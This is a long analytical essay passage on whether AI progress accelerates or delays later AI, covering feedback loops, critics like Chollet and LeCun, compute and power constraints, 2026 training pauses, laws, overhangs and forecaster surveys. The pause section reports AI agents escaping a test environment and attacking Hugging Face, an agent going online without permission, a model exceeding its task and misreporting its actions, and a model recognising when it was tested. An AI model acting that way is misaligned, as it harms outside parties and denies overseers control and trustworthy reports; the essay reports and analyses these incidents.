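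A weak but self-sustaining loop would be much harder to detect. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, the pace rises about 7% with each doubling of efficiency. If software supplied all the progress on Epoch's index, two doublings, which take about a year, would raise the pace from 14 points a year to 16. That change is well within the error of the public data, even though the same loop eventually drives efficiency to infinity in the model. The index's nearly straight line since 2024 is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump across the industry, but very little evidence against such a loop.

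Outsiders who saw an acceleration would also struggle to identify its cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. A rise in the index looks the same whether a company bought more chips, hired better researchers or used its models to improve the training code. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need each company's spending on experiments, staff and AI agents over the same months as its scores.

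## Evidence that AI could hold research back

The success of current AI affects where money, people and chips go, and some of them might have contributed more to later AI if they had gone elsewhere. But slower progress than companies want doesn't by itself show that the AI boom has caused a delay, because progress might have been even slower without it.

### The pull of language models

François Chollet, a former Google researcher who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, has made the boldest claim of a delay. In June 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can learn whatever people can) by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had stopped publishing its best research and other companies had followed. He also said the excitement over language models had drawn in people and money that could have gone to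 other ideas.

Chollet described a language model as a very large curve fitted to its training data, and said it works in situations close to that data but fails in new ones. He wanted to combine such models with program search, in which a computer tries many small programs until one fits the examples. Patel replied that his friends in AI expected to add reasoning quite easily, by rewarding models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers. Chollet thought adding reasoning was the hard part, but agreed that experience would show who was right.

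Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC test using a great deal of compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A newer version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts models into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8%. It also reports that Chollet now finds progress twice as fast as he had predicted and has brought his AGI forecast forward. His change of mind is good evidence because he designed the tests and the results went against his earlier view.

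Critics of language models can still claim some credit. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) points out that Astra solves the games by writing an explicit symbolic model of how each one works, an approach he had urged the field to pursue for nearly a decade. Perhaps companies would have developed this approach sooner if they had listened. But they developed it by extending language models, so these no longer look like the "off-ramp" from AGI that Chollet called them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize itself warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable.

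Chollet's estimate also becomes less plausible the sooner AGI arrives. If it arrived in 2030, a 5 to 10 year setback would mean that, without OpenAI's influence, researchers would have built it between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the best-known language model, GPT-3, scored 0% on his test, and no rival approach was close to general intelligence either.

The argument about talent has a similar weakness. Chollet said that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016. If 99% of today's researchers work on language models, the other 1% still outnumber the whole field of that time by ten to one. They may struggle to get chips or attention, but the boom also brings money to other approaches. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion to pursue a different approach, according to Dina (2026), in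 *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun now makes a version of Chollet's argument. In a New York Times interview from January 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’*, he criticizes a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley and predicts that language models will reach a dead end short of human-level intelligence. He argues that they can't plan and that their mistakes accumulate over long tasks. His company is building "world models", which predict the results of possible actions so that a system can choose one. According to Brown University (2026), he also warns that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that counts on language models reaching human level.

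A system that fails on 1% of steps and can't recover finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, but if it corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks model performance, makes essentially this reply to the point about mistakes in the same article, saying that models can try many options before they settle on an answer. The growth in time horizons also suggests that mistakes are less of an obstacle than they were.

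LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns the physical world, which neither coding tasks nor ARC's games test. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati agrees with him that language models don't lead to true intelligence, but adds that LeCun's own methods are unproven. Before leaving Meta, LeCun predicted that world models would be the dominant design within three to five years, according to ARPU, a blog that quotes the Wall Street Journal. That forecast still has several years to run. The value of LeCun's company also depends on his being right, which is a reason to discount his confidence much as one would an OpenAI researcher's.

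Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, the boom might not delay AGI, because researchers working on alternatives also use language models to write code. LeCun thinks Chinese companies could find the better approach first. Silicon Valley would then lose its lead, but the arrival date of AGI might hardly change. Concentrating research on language models delays AGI only if AGI needs an idea that the neglected approaches would have produced by now. Nobody has identified such an idea, and since 2024 the case that one is needed has become weaker for abstract reasoning than for robots. Uneven progress, fast in code and slow in the physical world, is more likely than an overall delay.

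### Secrecy

Chollet's other complaint, that AI companies now share less of their research, has held up better. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize with him, noted on the same podcast that the papers on GPT-4 and Gemini gave no technical detail, even though the transformer, the design behind both models, came from openly shared research. Marcus makes the same complaint about Astra. LeCun argues that "if everyone is open, the field as a whole progresses faster".

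Secrecy wastes effort because companies have to rediscover each other's methods. If three companies each find a different way to double the efficiency of training, and the methods work together, sharing them would make each company's training eight times as efficient instead of twice. In the growth model, this duplication lowers λ, the return to extra research. McCandlish implicitly accepted this mechanism when he defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's report.

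On the other hand, companies may invest so much in research partly because they can keep the results to themselves. Secrets also seem to give only short leads. OpenAI's 3-point lead over Anthropic on Epoch's index in September 2025 equalled less than three months of progress, and it had gone by the following June. That lead doesn't measure how far ahead both companies would be if they had pooled their methods, so the delay from secrecy could be longer. Secrecy plausibly causes real delay, though probably less for the leading companies than for universities, which lack the chips to rediscover much on their own.

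### Science as a whole

AI might also slow the wider science that feeds into computing, medicine and other fields. The largest study is by Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in Nature in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers, published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

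AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its most remote paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other, which suggests that researchers were crowding around popular problems rather than building on each other's work.

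According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%. This figure is the difference between AI papers and other papers from the same fields, not a fall over time. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have become broader over the same years.

The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Hao and colleagues found that scientists mostly use AI where data is plentiful. Suppose that researchers on skin cancer have millions of images and researchers on the origin of life have almost no data. If only the first group adopts AI, AI papers will cover fewer topics even though nobody has changed subject. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, which could explain the gap in output. Hao and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing people with similar early careers, and still found the gap,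 but they concede that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Observational data of this kind can show that AI research clusters around certain topics, but to show that AI moves scientists towards those topics, researchers would need to see what the same people or fields did before and after a tool arrived.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) comes closer to that. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold2. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Here AI broadened science by supplying data where there had been none. The effect hasn't yet reached early drug development, and laboratories determine structures by experiment at nearly the same rate as before. Evidence from one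 tool in one field can't overturn a study of six sciences, but it shows that AI doesn't always narrow research.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that science had problems before AI. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They think one reason may be that scientists can read only so much, so as papers multiply, readers fall back on famous work and overlook new ideas. If so, AI that makes papers easier to write will increase the number of papers without increasing how many scientists can read.

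They also describe several ways AI could harm research, whatever caused the slowdown. Scientists make mistakes with tools they don't understand, and machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI. Good predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory, as happened with the Earth-centred model of the planets. People may also stop learning from the problems they solve, which fits the trial in which programmers who had AI help understood less afterwards. There are early signs of the toll booth too. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science, reports that publishers need more human effort to check AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive.

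AI could also relieve the same bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use it to find errors in published papers, and their own team builds tests for AI agents that try to reproduce results. A commenter objects that the essay discusses tools like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it responds to are predicting what much more capable systems will do. The objection is fair, but people would still have to trust a more capable system's findings and act on them.

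Little of this carries over to AI research inside companies. Hao and colleagues left out computer science. Companies also don't need journals to find out whether a training method works, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that markets push companies to fix errors that can persist for years in academic science. They also describe AI as a field where some people put their names to nearly 100 papers a year while progress seems mostly flat, but flat progress is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in measured capability since 2024. Weak scientific institutions are therefore more likely to delay the benefits of AI in medicine or materials than to delay the arrival of better AI.

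### Customers and research

A chip that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. But customers bring in revenue, which the company can spend on more chips. The table compares two hypothetical companies that both start with 100 units of compute. Company A keeps 80% for research, and its total compute grows by half each year. Company B keeps only 40%, but its larger revenue lets it double its total compute every year.

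| Year | Research compute at A | Research compute at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 180 | 160 |
| 3 | 270 | 320 |
| 4 | 405 | 640 |

Customers hold company B's research back for over two years, then speed it up. If chips were so scarce that neither company could grow by more than 50% a year, B would have half as much research compute as A until the shortage ended.

Outsiders can't tell where real companies fall in this table. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 covers only its research compute. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips trained Astra and that another 400,000 would come into service. He didn't say how many of these chips would serve customers.

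Revenue also helps research only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. In June 2026, LeCun warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). That could be hard, since OpenAI is under pressure to make its models more affordable because cheaper rivals have become good enough for many uses (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*). If a company spends a dollar to serve a customer and earns 80 cents, serving that customer uses chips and money that could have gone to research. Even then, a growing number of customers may persuade investors to put in more than the company loses.

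The most direct evidence is METR's tentative finding that a lack of compute was not about to hold Anthropic back. Research competes for chips with customers and also with coding agents, which take up a fast-growing share of OpenAI's research compute. On balance, customers have probably hastened AI research, because it is hard to see who else would have paid for so many chips. That could change in any year when more chips aren't available at any price.

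### Memory, power and the grid

Companies may be unable to buy more chips when the factories are full, and chips are useless without electricity. If each of Huang's 400,000 chips needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw 800 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies can order chips faster than anyone can build power stations, transmission lines or memory factories.

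AI's part in these shortages varies. AI chips need a particularly fast kind of memory, which manufacturers make with much of the same equipment as ordinary memory, so a surge of orders from AI companies can cause a shortage of both. In the United States, developers of wind and solar farms were already waiting years for grid connections before the AI boom, and data centres have added to the demand. Local bans also limit where companies can build data centres.

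Even a shortage caused by AI demand is weak evidence that AI's success delays later AI, because the same demand can also increase supply. For example, the supply of AI memory might grow by 20% a year without a boom and by 50% a year with one, while companies want to double their supply every year. After three years of the boom, they would have 3.4 times their original supply. That is less than half of the eightfold increase they wanted, but about twice what they would have had without the boom. Their complaints about a shortage would be accurate, but AI research would still be further ahead than it would otherwise have been.

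Two effects could turn a shortage into a delay. High prices can shut out universities and small companies, which are the most likely to try something other than language models. Also, if the bubble LeCun describes burst, investors might spend less for years than they would have under steadier growth. The power stations and factories would survive a crash, but the chips would age, and laboratories that had planned on growing budgets would have to abandon projects halfway through. Neither effect has yet halted measured progress.

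Physical limits matter more for the speed of takeoff. AIs that did research a hundred times as fast as people could rewrite training software in days, but they would still have to wait for a memory factory or a grid connection. If experiments are as hard to replace as some growth models assume, software progress would slow to roughly the pace at which new hardware arrived. The boom could then bring human-level AI early, but AI could take years longer to become far superhuman than it would if only software mattered.

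## Pauses, incidents and laws that slow development

Shortages slow AI development, but companies and governments can also slow it on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, mostly after capable new models had done things nobody had authorised.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the training pause that followed. Separately, in August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra was able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal safety policy had committed the company to pausing at that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September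 that the model had reached it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic announced its own restrictions at the end of August.

| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | Length and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after 20 July | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
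| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra's possible ability to carry out cyberattacks | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Work resumed piece by piece, and release began in early September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in training got online without permission | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, with a restart on 1 October |

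OpenAI has resumed training its frontier models after the September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the internet during training.

Pausing one kind of work doesn't necessarily leave chips idle. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by a further 59.2%, but compute for its other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much compute as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2%. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. In the first weeks after the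 Hugging Face attack, however, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams moved their work into a more secure environment.

Permanent safeguards may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a company could then do about 17% less of that work, equivalent to losing two months every year. OpenAI's two training pauses of known length total 25 days. The company can buy more chips to make up for the monitoring, but this is a continuing expense.

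### One shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it wouldn't, because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task and didn't always report its actions accurately. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, considered the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry.

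Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The scrapped version was due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra. At the industry's usual 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that delay equals between 0.7 and 1.8 points of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in a single new model's score.

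Even this could overstate the delay. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1, the repairs delayed it by up to seven weeks. If it is a separate model that OpenAI would have finished in November anyway, customers only missed a version in between. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that the new model matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, so OpenAI had not fallen behind its main rival on that measure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 on safety grounds, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first public model OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

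The episode is good evidence that a company will hold back a nearly finished model when it expects to have a better one within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a company will do so when it has more to lose. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety policy probably both favoured holding it back. But OpenAI had also reduced the model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If customers want agents that persist, the same conflict could recur with each new version, and later decisions may be harder.

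Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that competition makes voluntary pauses fragile, because every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI has said in its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Rodriguez also reports that safety testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the original Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. However, OpenAI did keep its earlier promise to pause at the cyber threshold, even though that was expensive. Nobody yet knows whether it would pause if that meant losing its place among the leaders for a year.

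### Calls to slow down

The July attack made calls for a slowdown much more common. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories ask for coordination between countries, which Fortune takes to mean mainly the United States and China.

The AI Futures Project went further with a July proposal, described in Axios' *First look*, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to 2040. The United States and China would agree on a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would then advance over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Takeoff would therefore be both later and slower. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the proposal, thinks it is worth recommending even if nobody in power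 is likely to listen.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He urged companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. ETV Bharat points out that he wrote this while METR was measuring the doubling of Anthropic's own pace. His appeal doesn't strictly contradict that measurement, because the doubling built up over the previous year, and a slowdown that began in September would barely show in data that ended in October.

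Anthropic has since moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using it to help develop its successors. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

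A waiting period would have little effect on when human-level AI arrives but could slow takeoff considerably. If a company takes six months to produce each generation of models, a 14-day wait adds 8% to that time and a 90-day wait adds about half. If AI cuts the six months to one, a 90-day wait makes each generation take four months instead of one. In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time, so a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year and a 14-day wait at most 26. The limit is weaker if the company keeps working with its previous model during the wait, and OpenAI's figures for August suggest that researchers quickly find other uses for their compute.

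In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are good enough to continue. He sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano also worries that if a company slows down too late, delaying the use of a very powerful system it has already built, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. He therefore wants better security before takeoff begins.

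### Opposition, and the law so far

President Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei shares part of this concern. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he rejects a complete stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks companies can build it safely. He wants tighter export controls on chips so that American companies can be careful without losing their lead.

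The argument about China is as much about who develops the most advanced AI first as about when. If Chinese companies were six months behind and kept up their pace while American companies stopped for a year, the most advanced AI would arrive only about six months later than it otherwise would have, and it would be Chinese. If the Chinese companies had been learning mainly from American models, they would slow down too, and the delay would be longer.

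Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that warnings of doom discourage the investments that would make AI safer. Nvidia sells AI chips, so a slowdown would hurt it directly. Others doubt that restraint by one company achieves much. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that models anyone can download already have similar abilities. That may be true of ordinary attacks, but OpenAI restricted Astra because it seemed able to do more than the company's earlier models.

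Some lawmakers want much stricter rules than Amodei does. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban on recursive self-improvement would need to define the term narrowly, because under a broad definition every company whose engineers use AI to write training code is already doing it.

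Existing law does far less. The state bills that Anthropic backed in California, New York and Illinois are about transparency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. New York's takes effect only in January 2027. Such laws make companies disclose risks and incidents but don't stop them from training a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a general-purpose model off the European market, though a company could still train and use it elsewhere. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

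The US government can nevertheless act abruptly. In June it used export controls to ban Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the ban as proof that a government can pause AI, although he thought the reasons for it were poor. Anthropic released newer versions of Fable later in the year, so the ban is better evidence of the government's power than of any lasting delay.

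Local governments can block data centres. In 2025 the research project Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of American data centre projects blocked by local opposition and $46 billion delayed. These totals don't measure lost computing power, because a company that loses one site often builds on another. A local ban slows AI only to the extent that getting permits and electricity for the next site takes longer.

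### Whether a pause stores up a jump

One objection to pausing is that progress might catch up all at once afterwards. Suppose that AI companies' chips double every year, and that the largest training run uses 100 units of compute in year 0. Without a pause, the largest runs use 200 units in year 1, 400 in year 2 and 800 in year 3. If training instead stops after year 0 and restarts in year 3, but the companies keep buying chips at the same rate, the first new run can use all 800 units. The pause hasn't delayed the year 3 model, and people face an eightfold jump in compute instead of three doublings. Researchers call this unused capacity an *overhang*.

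The example assumes that companies keep buying chips they aren't allowed to train on. If they buy fewer, the result changes a great deal.

| Growth in chips during the pause | First run in year 3 | Jump from the last model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 800 units | 8-fold | None |
| 50% a year | 338 units | 3.4-fold | 1.2 years |
| 25% a year | 195 units | 2-fold | 2 years |
| None | 100 units | None | 3 years |

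Actual chip purchases would probably fall in the middle. Companies could still use the chips to serve customers, but much of today's investment depends on the expectation of better models. The restart doesn't have to be sudden, because the agreement that ends a pause could limit how fast training runs grow. The spare chips would still be dangerous, since any company or country that broke the agreement could make a large jump at once.

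Ideas can accumulate during a pause, as chips can. If researchers kept tripling training efficiency each year of a three-year pause, the first new run would gain another factor of 27 from software. Christiano's proposal would reduce this problem because it targets algorithmic progress. We can learn little about overhangs from the pauses of 2026, because they lasted weeks and OpenAI soon put most of the freed compute to other uses.

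In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. He used the overhang argument, that an early start would leave less spare hardware for a sudden jump, and argued that a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI found the failures only by letting staff use the model, then paused access and designed new tests. If researchers had stopped building such models in 2023, they would not have had these failures to study.

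The hardware part of the argument now looks weaker. It depends on chips accumulating with or without an AI boom, but companies built most of today's AI chips because of the boom. Altman himself sought huge sums for new chip factories in 2024. If the boom produces ten times as many chips by the time AI first matches human researchers, ten times as many AI researchers can start work immediately, and takeoff could be faster than one that started later. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Altman had joined the calls for a slower pace by September 2026.

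The value of a pause also depends on how people use it. During the September pause, OpenAI had its own agents test its security and fixed the weaknesses they found. Eleven days were enough for useful work of that kind, but alignment problems that nobody knows how to solve might take years, and some might not appear until somebody builds a more capable model.

### Date, speed or neither

So far, restraint has changed release dates by weeks and has probably had very little effect on timelines. If OpenAI had made no progress during its 25 days of training pauses, it would have lost about 1 point on Epoch's index at the industry's usual pace. It probably lost less, since much of the research continued. Anthropic's six-week delay could have a larger effect. At the pace of its recent public models, the company gains about 2.6 points in six weeks, but it can keep improving its methods while it waits,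 and pretraining hasn't started yet.

These estimates are rough because nobody can observe the same company without the pause. A company whose research compute grows by 5% a month could suspend 5% of its work and appear unaffected. Comparing OpenAI with a rival that didn't pause wouldn't help much, since the two would also differ in chips, staff and luck. OpenAI could get a better estimate from its own records by comparing projects that depended on Astra with similar projects that didn't. Outsiders know about the pauses mostly from the companies themselves, which may leave out delays they would rather hide and work that quietly continued.

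Small pauses could even bring later AI forward if losing a few weeks prevents an accident that would have led governments to shut down training for a year. But if each new incident makes lawmakers more willing to act, the pauses of 2026 may be the first steps towards rules that do slow takeoff. As Mowshowitz notes, the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its latest forecasts for 2027. A law like the one Amodei proposes would undermine that assumption.

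## Surveys and forecasts by insiders and outsiders

The AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion far sooner than most AI researchers did in the last large survey of them. Surveys and forecasting contests also include people who gain nothing from AI's success, so comparing the groups could show whether people with a stake in AI expect an intelligence explosion sooner. But two questions that seem equivalent can get answers more than half a century apart, so a comparison means little unless everyone answered the same question.

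### What published researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach human level. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the fullest account of the predicted dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

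The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of this.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

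The date moved earlier in every round. A good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, because forecasters should already have allowed for any change they could predict. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only mild evidence that the earlier forecasts were too late. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents gave the newest answers before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and so before nearly all the evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

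The people who replied may not be typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts sees a bias in the other direction, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues it draws on and their staff are probably underrepresented. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust it is. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but can't show whether people who expected early dates were more willing to reply than people who expected late ones.

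### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 round and more than a century in 2022. Taken literally, these gaps make little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job that way too.

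AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, but suspects that the wording and definitions contribute. People asked about occupations may think of the job that would be hardest to automate, such as surgery, while "every task" remains abstract. If so, their later date may reflect more careful thought. But it could also be too late if they picture today's robots replacing the surgeon.

A subtler change in wording also matters. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives some people a probability and asks for the year, and gives others a year and asks for the probability. Someone with a fully worked-out view would answer both consistently. Most people have no such view of events decades away and form one when asked, so the numbers in the question can affect their answer.

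AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range. Applied to data from before the latest round, this method gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is a fairer summary than either median. A company could accurately quote the same survey to say that researchers expect full automation in 2098, if it wanted to sound cautious, or in 2042, if it wanted to sound bold.

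Forecasts are even earlier under a looser definition of AGI. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. On a separate question, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself recursively. Two-thirds thought AGI was here or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but others probably answered each question without thinking of the other.

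### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the April and May round. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

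These dates are for a demanding milestone, in which AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. They are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the year with even odds overall is later than 2050.

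An intelligence explosion would need AI to outperform people in just one occupation, AI research. The panel could therefore expect AI to take over that job long before 2050. But if that quickly led to AI that was better than people at everything, as the fast view predicts, AGI would follow within a few years. So most of the panel must doubt either that AI will take over AI research soon or that AGI would quickly follow.

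A median forecast can also obscure a substantial chance of very fast progress. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. One reader objected that the summary had probably misreported the answers to this question, so the figure may be unreliable.

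The institute also asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a question that will soon have a clear answer. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Naam gives that model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would mean AI had passed all three year-end forecasts nearly eight months early.

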